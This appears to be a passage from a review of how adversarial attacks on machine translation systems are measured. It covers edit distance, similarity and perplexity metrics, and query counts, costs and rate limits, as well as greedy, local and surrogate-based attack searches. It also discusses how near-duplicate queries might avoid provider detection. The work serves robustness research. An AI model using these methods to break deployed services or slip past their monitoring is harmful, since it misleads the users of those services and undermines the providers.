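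### Nonsense has no original

Some attacks have no original text from which to measure an edit distance. Chertkov and colleagues looked for strings of seven Russian letters that are not words but that online services translate into English words. DeepL translated "дачэщйч" as "Dachshund", Google translated "ъувщжёь" as "Knight", and Yandex translated "здблоьп" as "hello". These are failures, because a sound system would leave the string alone or report that it could not translate it. Measuring from an empty text would not help, since every seven-letter string, including real words, is seven insertions away from it.

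The researchers used perplexity instead, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text *w* of *d* tokens it is

s(w) = exp( −(1/d) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A text has a perplexity of 100 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 100. The search favoured strings with high perplexity in Russian and low perplexity in English, meaning Russian gibberish that translates into plausible English. Perplexity suits this case because it can be computed from a single text, but for the same reason it can't show whether an edited sentence still means what the original did.

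### Checking meaning and fluency

The most common automatic check on meaning is embedding similarity. A sentence encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The number depends heavily on the encoder and the metric. Sadrizadeh and colleagues scored the same attacked sentences for English-French on Marian with three learned metrics. TransFool got 0.85 with the Universal Sentence Encoder, 0.95 with BERTScore and 0.65 with BLEURT-20. The choice of metric can also change which of two attacks scores higher. On mBART50, kNN scored slightly higher than TransFool with the Universal Sentence Encoder (0.85 to 0.84), but lower with both of the other metrics.

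An attack's average edit size and similarity can also be misleading. An attack usually fails on many sentences, and the averages include those failures. The table gives the English-French results for white-box attacks on Marian. The first figure in each cell covers all attacked sentences, and the second covers only those on which the attack halved the BLEU score.

| Attack | Token error rate (%) | Similarity | Perplexity |
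|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 13.9 → 15.3 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 182 → 230 |
| kNN | 19.2 → 24.5 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 390 → 747 |
| Seq2Sick | 14.0 → 25.3 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 175 → 649 |

Seq2Sick changed a quarter of the tokens in the sentences it broke, but only about 10% in those it failed to break. The failures pulled its average down, so over all sentences its edits seem to be the same size as TransFool's. Seq2Sick's version of the Oregon sentence begins "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments".

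The perplexity column shows the same effect. Human raters found TransFool's sentences more fluent than those from the other two attacks, although Seq2Sick has the lowest perplexity over all sentences, which should mean the most natural English.

Unlike perplexity, a grammar checker identifies particular errors. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker called LanguageTool on the output of TextFooler and of GeneticAttack, another attack that swaps synonyms. In 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, it found more errors than in the original text. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which appeared 294 times in the changed texts and 20 times in the originals. But "Biden just lost the election" is good English, so a grammar checker wouldn't flag it, and a perplexity check probably wouldn't either.

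Human raters can judge meaning directly, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues found that when people are asked how "similar" two texts are, they tend to give high ratings to texts that share many words, even when the meanings differ. The researchers recommend asking whether the changes preserve the original meaning. Raters in the *TransFool* study judged whether the changed sentence was "similar to the reference text", and gave TransFool an average of 67.8 out of 100. Under their instructions, this score means the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in some details. The wording of the question may have made the score somewhat too high, although the instructions probably limited the effect.

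### When the constraints match human judgement

Morris and colleagues also measured how many successful attacks remain when the edits have to satisfy human readers. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the edits preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, so both fell short.

They then looked for automatic limits that would meet the standard. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the answers they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the embeddings of swapped words, where TextFooler had accepted 0.5. They then had people rate examples generated at several levels of sentence similarity. On average, people agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. The researchers built both limits and a grammar check into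 a stricter version of TextFooler.

On the three datasets with human ratings, the average rating rose from between 3.0 and 3.4 to about 4. Across five datasets, the success rate fell from 85% to 95% of texts with TextFooler to 5% to 15% with the stricter version. Most of TextFooler's successes had apparently relied on edits that readers would not accept. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than 2 percentage points.

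This would have been hard to predict from the share of changed words. On short film reviews, TextFooler changed 19% of the words and the stricter version changed 11%, a moderate difference, but the success rate fell from 87% with TextFooler to 11% with the stricter version.

The choice of limits also distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often.

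All these experiments used classifiers, so the size of the fall may not carry over to translation, where an attack can partly succeed, but the direction seems to. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues applied a similar filter to their translation attacks, success rates fell as they required more similarity, though TransFool still succeeded more often than kNN and Seq2Sick at every level. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) build the similarity requirement into their attack on translation systems. The attack draws its edits from paraphrases, and they judge its success by both how well the source keeps its meaning and how much the translation loses.

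### What to report beside the distance

Edit distance is a good measure of how much of the text an attacker changed. It is also a reasonable guide to how noticeable the changes are when comparing attacks that make the same kind of visible edit, counted in the same unit. For example, a sentence with two scrambled words usually looks less odd than one with six.

Edit distance is a weaker guide to meaning, even when all edits are counted in the same unit. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences, with one, two or three words replaced in each attack. The ratings varied even among pairs with the same number of replaced words, which a word count treats as equal. The chrF score accounted for part of this variation, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.59.

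An evaluator should therefore state the unit of edit distance, name the tokenizer if the unit is tokens, and report the edit size for successful attacks separately from the average over all attempts. The evaluator should also report a source similarity score, with the encoder and any threshold, and human ratings of a sample, with the question the raters answered. If an attack is supposed to produce natural text, the evaluator also needs a measure of fluency.

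Measuring an attack on character encoding requires two distances, one for the stored text and one for the text on the screen. The title of the *Bad Characters* paper contains 1,000 invisible characters, so its stored form is 1,000 edits from the title a reader sees, but the two look the same on screen.

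## What counts as a query, and what does it cost?

Edit distance describes the attacker's final sentence but doesn't measure the work of finding it. Researchers usually measure that work by the number of queries, though they differ in which submissions they count.

### An account for one attack

Suppose an attacker wants to break the translations of 100 sentences and may test up to 50 changed versions, or candidates, of each. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on 1,000 translations from the target system. The attack then succeeds on 60 sentences, after an average of 20 candidates each, and fails on the other 40 after all 50 candidates. The attacker judges damage by translating each output back into the source language with a second model. The target's output varies a little, so the attacker submits each successful candidate twice more to confirm the result. The table counts the queries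 in this made-up case.

| Purpose | Calculation | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the original sentences | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Testing candidates where the attack succeeds | 60 × 20 | 1,200 |
| Testing candidates where the attack fails | 40 × 50 | 2,000 |
| Checking the stopping rule | same translations as above | 0 |
| Back-translating | 3,420 runs of the second model | 0 |
| Collecting training data for the surrogate | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
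| Repeating successful candidates | 60 × 2 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **4,420** |

The attacker could accurately report any of four figures. The attack tried an average of 20 candidates per sentence when it succeeded, and 32 across all sentences. Counting every query, it used 44 queries per attacked sentence, or 74 per success.

Failed attacks often use the most queries, because the attacker exhausts the budget on them. Doubling the budget to 100 candidates could add 2,000 queries without producing another success, in which case an average over successes alone would not change.

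Checks of the stopping rule are easy to count twice or not at all. In the example, the translation that tests a candidate also tells the attacker whether to stop. The black-box version of TransFool, by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, instead finds its candidates on a surrogate and queries the target only to check whether the BLEU score has fallen far enough. The attack may run for 500 rounds, but it checks only sentences it has not produced before, so it makes far fewer queries. They report an average of 27 per sentence for English to French. The stopping threshold is 40% of the original translation's BLEU score, so the attacker also needs a translation of the original sentence. They do not make clear whether the 27 includes that query.

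Back-translations belong in a separate column because they go to a different model. If the attacker runs that model locally, they use only computing time. If the model is a paid service, they can roughly double the bill. The choice of model can also affect the result. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran WSLS, the word-replacement attack by Zhang and colleagues, on an English-German system, it made 1,262 queries per sentence with a 44% success rate using one back-translation model, and 1,307 queries with a 52% success rate using another.

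Definitions also differ on whether the final submission counts as a query. *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), defines query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final adversarial input. By that definition, an attacker who prepares a sentence without querying the target and then submits it once has made no queries, though others would count one.

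### One-off and per-sentence queries

Some queries recur with every sentence, while others, such as those that train a surrogate, happen once. If an attack needs F one-off queries and c queries for each of N sentences, then

total = F + cN

average per sentence = c + F/N

The average therefore depends on how many sentences the attacker plans to attack. F/N can be close to zero for a researcher with a large test set, but it equals F for someone who wants to break one particular sentence.

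Research on face recognition offers a good example of how to report query counts. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a recognition model's outputs. It lists one-off queries and queries per person separately, then gives totals for 1, 10 and 50 people. One attack, RLBMI, needs no one-off queries but 80,000 per person. Another, Mirror, needs 100,000 at the start and 20,000 per person. RLBMI therefore needs fewer queries for one person (80,000 against 120,000) but far more for ten (800,000 against 300,000), a reversal that a single figure for each attack would hide.

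In translation, training an imitation model can take millions of one-off queries. To imitate the English-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran, Wallace and colleagues had each system translate about 4.5 million sentences. They then tested three of their attacks on a common set of 200 sentences, which works out to more than 22,000 training queries per test sentence for each system. By comparison, the WSLS search averaged 1,423 queries per sentence for English to French in tests by Sadrizadeh and colleagues. At that rate, it would take about 3,100 sentences to reach 4.5 million queries. But an imitation model can be reused for other kinds of attack, and Wallace and colleagues used theirs for several.

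### The TDOA attack: one query or 51?

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report an unusually low query count in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. One version of their attack, TDOA-1, submits its best candidate for each text, and another, TDOA-5, submits its best five. They list these as one and five queries per text in their results for Google, Alibaba and Baidu's translation services.

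TDOA trains a surrogate on the target's outputs for a set of auxiliary texts, then prepares its candidates on that surrogate. Collecting the outputs takes one query per text, and the published counts exclude these queries. Wang and colleagues allow the attacker 50 auxiliary texts. They describe one classification result as achieved "with 50 queries" in their discussion, but their table lists it under one query.

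It is uncertain whether the translation experiment also used 50 auxiliary texts, because its description does not give the number. If it did, the true counts are as follows.

| Texts attacked | TDOA-1, total | TDOA-1, per text | TDOA-5, total | TDOA-5, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 550 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.05 | 5,050 | 5.05 |

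The omission hardly matters for a test set of 1,000 texts, but it changes the ranking when there are only a few. On Google's English-French system, Wang and colleagues list 5.64 queries per text for Morpheus, an attack that alters the inflection of words, 18.23 for TransFool and 45.71 for the attack by Chertkov and colleagues. TDOA-1 would need more queries than Morpheus for up to ten texts, and more than any of the three for a single text.

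These totals leave out the translations of the original texts. An attacker using TDOA-1 doesn't need them, because the attack ends when the changed text is submitted, but an evaluator needs them to calculate the relative decrease from the old score to the new one. Including them would add at most one query per text, bringing the average for 100 texts to at most 2.5. The average would be lower if some of the auxiliary texts were also attacked, since the attacker would already have their translations.

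### When the same text gets different translations

So far, we have counted one query per text, which assumes that the system always translates a text the same way. That holds if the system always picks its most probable token and nobody changes the model. A system that picks tokens partly at random can return a different translation on the next call. A provider may also vary the translations on purpose. Wallace and colleagues mention drawing the model's parameters from a distribution as one way to slow down people who copy models, though they don't expect it to stop them.

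Random variation can make a failed search look successful. Suppose an attacker's edits do no harm, but the system produces a bad translation 2% of the time anyway. After 100 candidates, the chance of at least one bad translation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so an attacker who stops at the first one would usually report a success.

Confirming a result takes few extra queries, because only the apparent successes need repeating. If a candidate must appear to succeed three times in a row to be accepted, the chance of accepting any of the 100 harmless ones is below 0.1%, as long as the errors are independent. The harmless candidates would produce about two false alarms on average, so the repeats would add only two or three queries.

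Comparing candidates during the search takes more queries. Many attacks choose between edits whose scores differ only slightly, and random variation can easily hide such a small difference. Averaging over *k* calls shrinks the random part of the score only by a factor of √k, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The original sentence also needs repeated queries, since its translation is the baseline for scoring every edit.

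Systems also change over time. Google updates the Basic edition of its translation service on a "semi-regular cadence", according to its *Overview of the Cloud Translation API*. An attack that worked one month may fail the next, and a baseline from before an update is no longer a fair comparison. Researchers can partly deal with this by recording the date and the model, and by translating the original again when they test the final candidate. Wallace and colleagues dated their examples to April 2020, possibly for this reason.

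### Price

Translation services charge mainly by the character. As of August 2026, Google's *Cloud Translation pricing* gives a rate of $20 per million characters for the standard NMT model, after 500,000 free characters a month. Spaces count, and so does any text that the system leaves untranslated. A 120-character sentence therefore costs $0.0024 per query. For 27 queries and for 1,423, the bills are

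27 × 120 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.065

1,423 × 120 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $3.42

The second bill would put off few people who had only one sentence to attack, but for 1,000 sentences the bills are about $65 and $3,415 before the free allowance. That allowance covers 154 sentences a month at 27 queries each, but only two at 1,423. Google's translation language model costs $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million characters of output, so the bill is about the same if the translation is as long as the source.

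TDOA leaves 50 queries out of its count. They would cost only 12 cents at this sentence length, but the omission matters when comparing attacks.

Training data for a surrogate can cost far more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that translating their 641 million characters of English would cost $12,803 with Google or $6,000 with a Bing subscription. Google charges the same rate today. They also estimated that a program collecting the translations from a free public web page, at five seconds per sentence, would take about 6,200 machine hours and cost roughly $10 on the cheapest cloud computers. An attacker could therefore pay much less than the official price if the website doesn't block the program.

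### Rate limits and delay

Providers also limit how fast a customer can submit text. By default, Google's Advanced edition allows 6,000 requests and six million characters a minute, with no daily limit on characters. Yandex's *Quotas and limits in Translate* lists much lower defaults of 20 calls a second and one million characters an hour, though customers can ask for more.

Each query also takes time. Microsoft gives a typical delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds for texts of up to 100 characters. The table applies these figures to 120-character sentences, with one per request.

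| | 27 queries per sentence | 1,423 queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for one sentence, one query after another | 4–8 seconds | 4–7 minutes |
| 1,000 sentences at Google's request limit | 4.5 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1,000 sentences at Yandex's hourly limit | 3.2 hours | 7 days |

With a paid Google account, price is a bigger obstacle than speed. Yandex's default quota makes an attack that needs many queries inconveniently slow. Sadrizadeh and colleagues could not run WSLS against Google Translate because of a daily limit on queries, although they did run TransFool. Google's current default quotas set no daily limit for paying customers.

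One request can contain many queries. Microsoft accepts up to 1,000 texts per request, totaling at most 50,000 characters. At 120 characters per sentence, a request can hold 416 sentences, so 1,423 queries would fit into four requests. Combining them would not change the bill, because Microsoft charges by the character.

An attack that chooses each edit after seeing the last translation cannot use such batches, because it has to wait for each result. The differential evolution search that Boucher and colleagues used can submit a round of 32 candidates at once, so its delay depends on the number of rounds. Researchers who report "requests" or "API calls" should therefore say how many texts each one contained.

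### The chance of being noticed

Searching for an attack on one sentence produces hundreds of nearly identical requests. Li and colleagues point out the same problem in face recognition attacks, which submit many similar faces while working on one person. They expect a cloud provider to detect this easily and stop the attack. A translation provider could run a similar check by measuring the edit distance between a customer's recent requests.

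Such a check would also flag innocent users, because someone polishing a letter in a translation window may submit dozens of versions of the same sentence. Wallace and colleagues raise a related problem with a method that looks for runs of unusual inputs, since ordinary users sometimes submit unusual text too. The provider has to choose a threshold, and 27 versions of a sentence would be much easier to mistake for ordinary editing than 1,423.

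Google and Microsoft publish limits on volume, not similarity, so an attacker can learn little from them about how many near-copies would attract attention. Microsoft does watch for at least one odd pattern of use. It reserves the right to restrict its free language detection calls if a customer makes over 100 times as many of them as paid calls.

The kind of query matters as well as the number. The 4.5 million sentences that Wallace and colleagues submitted were mostly different from one another, like the text of a customer with many documents to translate. A check for near-copies would probably miss them, but a check on volume might catch them.

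### When the count hardly matters

A developer who tests their own system pays no charge per character, faces no rate limit and doesn't need to avoid detection. Suya and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which an attacker has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and can query it as often as they like but can't read its parameters.

In these cases the real limit is computing time, which the query count measures poorly. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks over the same running time, because some do better when they can fit in more rounds. Work on a surrogate also takes time but adds no queries. On one A100 graphics processor, Sadrizadeh and colleagues needed 43 seconds to generate an example with TransFool and 1,905 seconds with WSLS. WSLS took 44 times as long and made about 53 times as many queries. If those times are per sentence, as they seem to be, 1,000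 sentences would take 12 hours with TransFool and 22 days with WSLS.

A developer may still want to count queries to judge how likely an outsider is to find the same fault, because the outsider would have to pay for every query. If the developer only wants to find faults and fix them, it makes little difference whether a fault took 30 queries to find or 3,000.

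## How does searching on the target system trade queries against edits?

An attacker with no surrogate model can only find out which edits do harm by submitting them to the target system. Attacks of this kind range from random typos, which need no feedback, to searches that submit thousands of versions of the same sentence. An attacker who submits more queries can usually do more damage with the same number of edits, but each further query tends to add less.

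### Random typos

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added random noise to French, German and Czech talks before translating them into English. They swapped two neighbouring letters inside each word, shuffled all its letters except the first and last, shuffled the whole word, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For comparison, they inserted real mistakes collected from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories and essays by language learners. They had a real mistake for about 40% of the French words.

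On a French system, BLEU fell from 42.5 to 10.5 with letter swaps, to 8.3 with keyboard typos and to 1.7 when all the letters in each word were shuffled. Real mistakes, which affected fewer words, lowered it to 17.4. Google Translate did no better with the real mistakes in French, where its BLEU fell from 43.3 to 16.7. Running Google's spell checker before translation raised the score only to 21.4.

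These edits needed no queries, but they were extensive: the swaps changed every word of four letters or more.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then found that choosing edits with gradients, rather than at random, made little difference when they changed every word. An attacker who edits every word has few choices left to make. Random insertions left the French system with a BLEU score of 4.85, and chosen insertions left it with 4.74. In German, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones (4.74 against 4.94). The gap was wider when the attack replaced letters (6.98 for random and 4.27 for chosen replacements in French), because the attacker also has to choose the new letter.

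Choosing edits well mattered much more when the attacker had to remove a particular word from the translation. In French, the random attacker needed about four times as many character changes and queries as the gradient-guided one.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from recurrent and convolutional networks, which Transformers have since replaced. Developers can also train a system to cope with typos. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their French model on keyboard typos, its score on text with such typos rose from 12 to 36, close to the original model's 37.5 on clean text, but it still scored below 5 on fully shuffled words. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later found that the right mix of artificial typos, including insertions and deletions, also protects against real mistakes. An attacker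 who makes no queries therefore has to assume that the developers did not train the system on the kind of noise used in the attack.

### Changing the forms of words

Morpheus, the attack that alters inflections, adds a small amount of search. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack, which was built to find out how translation systems treat people who may inflect words differently from standard English because they speak a dialect or learned English as a second language.

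The attack works through a sentence from left to right. At each noun, verb or adjective, it submits the sentence once with each alternative form of that word and keeps the form that lowers the BLEU score most. It then moves to the next word with that change in place. It stops if the score reaches zero. If the first pass ends with the score above zero, the attack makes a second pass from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

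With *t* words to inflect and *f* other forms of each, one pass takes t·f queries and two take 2·t·f. English words usually have fewer than five forms. A sentence with 12 words to inflect and four alternatives for each would take 48 queries, or 96 with the second pass. Wang and colleagues list an average of 5.64 queries per text for Morpheus, which would cover only one or two words at this rate, so they presumably used very short texts or a much easier stopping rule.

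Tan and colleagues attacked 3,003 English news sentences on a large English-French Transformer. Choosing word forms at random lowered BLEU from 43.2 to 30.4, or by 30%. Morpheus, which searches on the target system, lowered it to 20.6, or by 52% (the paper prints 56%, which does not match its own scores). The search therefore lowered BLEU by about 10 more points with the same kind of edit. In one sentence, an official told Fox News that Israeli warplanes had struck a Syrian port. After "struck" was changed to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News", the French translation was about Nicolas Sarkozy travelling to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

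Morpheus sets no limit on the number of words it changes and relies on each change being mild. Tan and colleagues showed 130 of the more damaging news examples to crowd workers, who judged that about 95% of them could plausibly have been written by a person. When they asked only native speakers from the US, the figure was 91%.

They also tried testing every word independently against the original sentence and then combining the best forms. This takes about as many queries per pass as the step-by-step version, but the attacker can submit them all in one batch instead of waiting for each word's result. The BLEU score was 20.9, almost as low as with the step-by-step version. On a question-answering model the step-by-step version had a clearer advantage, so the combined effect of several changes may matter more for some tasks than for others.

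### Greedy word replacement

An attacker who can replace words with different words has many more options. If the attacker replaces five words in a 25-word sentence and has 10 candidates for each, there are 53,130 ways to choose the words and 100,000 ways to choose their replacements, which makes about 5.3 billion possible sentences. Greedy methods avoid trying most of these by choosing one replacement at a time.

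In random-order greedy replacement, the attacker first picks *m* positions at random. At the first position they submit *k* versions of the sentence, keep the most damaging, and go on to the next position:

queries = k·m

In greedy-order replacement, the attacker tests every candidate at every position before making the first replacement, which takes k·n queries. They keep the most damaging replacement, then test all the candidates at the n − 1 remaining positions, and so on:

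queries = k·(n + (n−1) + … + (n−m+1)) = k·m·(2n − m + 1) / 2

The attacker must retest the remaining positions after each replacement because the effect of one replacement can depend on the others. In the example, random order takes 10 × 5 = 50 queries and greedy order takes 10 × (25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21) = 1,150. Greedy order needs 23 times as many queries, but both methods change five words, so their word-level edit distances are the same.

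The gap widens with longer sentences. If the attacker always replaces a fifth of the words, lengthening the sentence from 25 to 50 words doubles the random-order count to 100 but roughly quadruples the greedy-order count, to 4,550.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared greedy replacement with several alternatives on text classifiers. In one, the attacker first ranks the words by deleting or masking each in turn to see how much the output changes, which takes *n* queries, and then replaces them in order of importance. Another, beam search, keeps the *b* most damaging sentences after each step, instead of only the best one, and tries further replacements in each. The table applies these methods to the same example, not counting the query for the original sentence.

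| Search | Queries | 25 words, 10 candidates, 5 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | k·m | 50 |
| Ranked order | n + k·m | 75 |
| Greedy order | k·(n + (n−1) + … + (n−m+1)) | 1,150 |
| Beam search with b = 4 | at most k·(n + b·((n−1) + … + (n−m+1))) | 3,850 |

Ranking appears to save many queries here, but the saving depends on having many candidates to test. In one of the experiments by Yoo and colleagues, on short texts with strict limits on synonyms, ranking took 22 queries per success and plain greedy search took seven. Probably so few replacements were acceptable that testing them all took fewer queries than ranking the words. On long reviews, ranking saved hundreds or thousands of queries.

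### WSLS: improving on the greedy result

WSLS, the word-replacement attack by Zhang and colleagues, first replaces words in greedy order, then tries to improve the result by moving replacements to different words. It measures damage by round-trip translation.

The attack prepares two things without querying the target. For each word, it takes the 10 closest words in the embedding space of a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words. A parser removes candidates that would upset the grammar. The same language model then gives each word a saliency score:

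S(x, wᵢ) = 1 − P(wᵢ | the other words of x)

The language model assigns this probability to the original word when that word is hidden. In "Paris is the capital of France", "capital" is easy to guess, so its saliency is low. In "She bought a lamp", many other words could replace "lamp", so its saliency is high. Zhang and colleagues expect words with high saliency to be easier to attack, because the context does less to determine them.

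The local search begins after greedy-order replacement has changed 20% of the words. It uses three kinds of step, called walks. Each walk restores a replaced word and replaces another, so the number of changed words stays the same.

The saliency walk tries restoring each replaced word in turn, starting with the least salient. Each time, it tests the candidates at the five most salient positions that still hold their original words. It stops once it finds a sentence at least as damaging as the best one from the previous step. The certain walk does the same but tests the candidates at every unchanged position.

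The random walk restores one replaced word at random and continues from the best sentence it can then find, even if that sentence is less damaging than the one before. This lets the search escape from a sentence that no single swap can improve but that is not the most damaging one available. Another rule stops it from immediately changing the same position again.

One round consists of a saliency walk, then a random walk and a certain walk, then another of each. Whenever a walk finds a new best sentence, a new round starts from that sentence. The attack ends when a round brings no improvement.

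For the 25-word example, the saliency walk tests up to 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 sentences, a random walk 5 × 10 = 50 and a certain walk up to 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000. A full round therefore takes up to 2,350 queries, on top of 1,150 for the greedy start, though early stops will often reduce this. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured an average of 1,423 queries for WSLS on English to French, which is between the 1,150 for the greedy start alone and the total of up to 3,500 with a full round added.

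### What the extra search achieved

Zhang and colleagues attacked a Chinese-English Transformer with simpler versions of WSLS to test how much each part of the method contributes. Every version replaced 20% of the words. The table gives the loss in round-trip BLEU, both in points and as a percentage.

| Search | Minutes per sentence | Mean decrease | Mean percentage decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.34 | 48.09 | 70.4% |
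| Greedy order | 2.87 | 65.34 | 95.3% |
| WSLS | 8.23 | 66.03 | 96.2% |
| Greedy start, local search without saliency | 25.47 | 67.10 | 96.6% |
| Random start, local search without saliency | 33.27 | 65.62 | 94.8% |

Going from random to greedy order took about two and a half more minutes and added 17 points of damage, or nearly seven points a minute. The local search in WSLS took about five more minutes and added 0.7 points. Dropping the saliency scores and searching more widely took another 17 minutes and added 1.1 points, or about 0.06 points a minute.

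Part of the reason is that greedy replacement had already removed 95% of the original sentences' round-trip score of about 71, leaving little room for further damage. A longer search might gain more on a more robust system or with a tighter limit on edits. If only 5% of the words could be replaced, for example, the choice of words would probably matter more, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

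Local search benefits from a good starting point. In the bottom row, local search from a random start took almost 12 times as long as greedy replacement alone and did about the same damage. An older attack that picks both the words and their replacements at random still removed 52% of the round-trip score, so an attacker who can replace a fifth of the words can do a lot of harm without any search.

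The paper reports this comparison in minutes, not queries. Greedy order needs 23 times as many queries as random order for a 25-word sentence, but it took only about eight times as long here. Running many candidates through the model together may explain some of the difference, as may time spent on steps that do not depend on the number of candidates. The times probably also include the back-translations. Someone who had to pay for each query could find greedy replacement worse value than the table suggests.

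### Searching with a probability table

Chertkov and colleagues use a more general search method to look for Russian gibberish that translates into English words. They choose from 33⁷, or about 42.6 billion, possible strings of seven Russian letters.

Their optimiser, PROTES, keeps a probability for every possible string. A full table would be far too large, so it stores the probabilities as a tensor train, a chain of small tables with one for each letter position. In each round it draws 50 strings from this distribution, gets their translations, and picks the five with the lowest loss:

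P(w) = s(T[w]) − s(w) + penalty

Here s is perplexity and T[w] is the translation of the string w, so a low loss means that the Russian is improbable and its English translation is probable. The penalty rules out translations that are very short or contain characters other than letters. The optimiser then adjusts the tables to make strings like the best five more probable, and draws new strings. The budget of 1,000 queries allows 20 rounds, and the attacker can submit each round as a batch.

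On DeepL, the best loss was −25.1 after 50 queries, −30.4 after 300, −34.8 after 650 and −35.3 after 1,000, so the last 350 queries lowered it by only 0.5. With 100 strings per round and larger adjustments to the tables, the optimiser reached −34.0 after only 200 queries and −42.9 after 700. Changing these settings helped more than adding hundreds of queries, although each configuration was run only once. Chertkov and colleagues expect a bigger budget to bring further improvement.

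A lower loss did not always mean a better result. The system translated a string with a loss of −30.4 as "ssgvle", which is not an English word, but translated another with a loss of −25.1 as "Feelings".

Chertkov and colleagues ran the search again to combine seven of these strings into a phrase. DeepL translated one of the resulting nonsense phrases as "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". The attack has no original text, so there is no edit size to weigh against its queries. The same optimiser could in principle choose replacement words for a real sentence, with a penalty for each change, but they did not try this.

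### More damage or a smaller edit

An attacker with spare queries can keep the edit size fixed and search for more damage, as WSLS does, or fix the level of damage that counts as success and search for a smaller edit that achieves it.

Suppose that halving the BLEU score of the 25-word sentence takes five replacements in random order but only two in greedy order. The random-order attack makes 50 queries and the greedy attack makes 10 × (25 + 24) = 490, so the greedy attack uses 440 more queries to change three fewer words. Restoring the five words one at a time after the random-order attack would take only five more queries, but it would not find a better pair of words elsewhere in the sentence.

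Yoo and colleagues show how much smaller an edit can get. They attacked a classifier that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative, so every successful attack did the same damage by flipping the label. All the searches chose from the same replacements. They report the share of words changed only for reviews that every search broke, which makes the edits comparable, but they average the queries over all of each search's successes.

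| Search | Queries per success | Words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked order | 187 | 6.5% | 33% |
| Greedy order | 810 | 3.4% | 40% |
| Beam search with b = 8 | 5,546 | 3.2% | 43% |

About 620 extra queries nearly halved the size of the edit, and a further 4,700 reduced it by 0.2 percentage points. Returns diminished similarly in the WSLS experiment, though the classifier also returned its probabilities to the attacker, which a translation service would not.

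Each run of the invisible-character attack by Boucher and colleagues tests 32 candidates at the start and in each of up to ten rounds, so it needs up to 352 queries whether it is allowed one change or five. An attacker who wants the most damage can run it once with five changes. One who wants the smallest edit can run it with one change, then two, and so on up to five until the translation breaks, which takes up to 1,760 queries.

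Attackers can also accept a larger edit to save queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares ways of selecting words when attacking text classifiers, and reports "a modest 2% increase in edits for a double-digit drop in queries" on one group of models. On a set of news articles, its hybrid method needed 138 queries per success against a small BERT classifier, compared with 153 for greedy selection. The hybrid method's success rate was 72%, compared with 73% for greedy selection.

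## How do surrogate models and trained rewriters reduce queries?

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target system by running the search on a different model and submitting only the results. The search may still test thousands of sentences, but the target system translates few or none of them.

### Why an attack carries over to another model

This approach relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example built on one model often works against another, even one with a different architecture and training data. Translation models mostly learn from similar texts in similar ways, so they tend to share weaknesses.

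How often an attack transfers depends partly on how alike the models are. Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on separate halves of a collection of German-English talks and found that 11.5% of attacks transferred between them. When they instead trained the attacker's model on the target's translations, 38% transferred.

The transfer rate also depends on what counts as success. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran the kNN attack on Marian with full access to the model, then gave the same altered sentences to mBART50. The attack halved the BLEU score for 36.5% of English-French translations on Marian and 33.7% on mBART50. These rates are close, but kNN often garbles the source ("Theve eager is Oregon"), and almost any system's translation of such a sentence would score badly against the old reference. Attacks that must produce a particular wrong word transfer less often. When Wallace and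 colleagues tried to turn a word in the translation into its antonym, only 12% to 23% of the attacks that worked on their own models also worked on the production systems.

The table shows how many queries each method in this section makes to the target, including the final submission.

| Method | Where the search runs | One-off queries | Queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | Public translation model | None | 27 on average (English-French) |
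| Relaxed optimisation | Public translation model | None | 100 |
| Imitation | Copy of the target | About 4.5 million | 1 |
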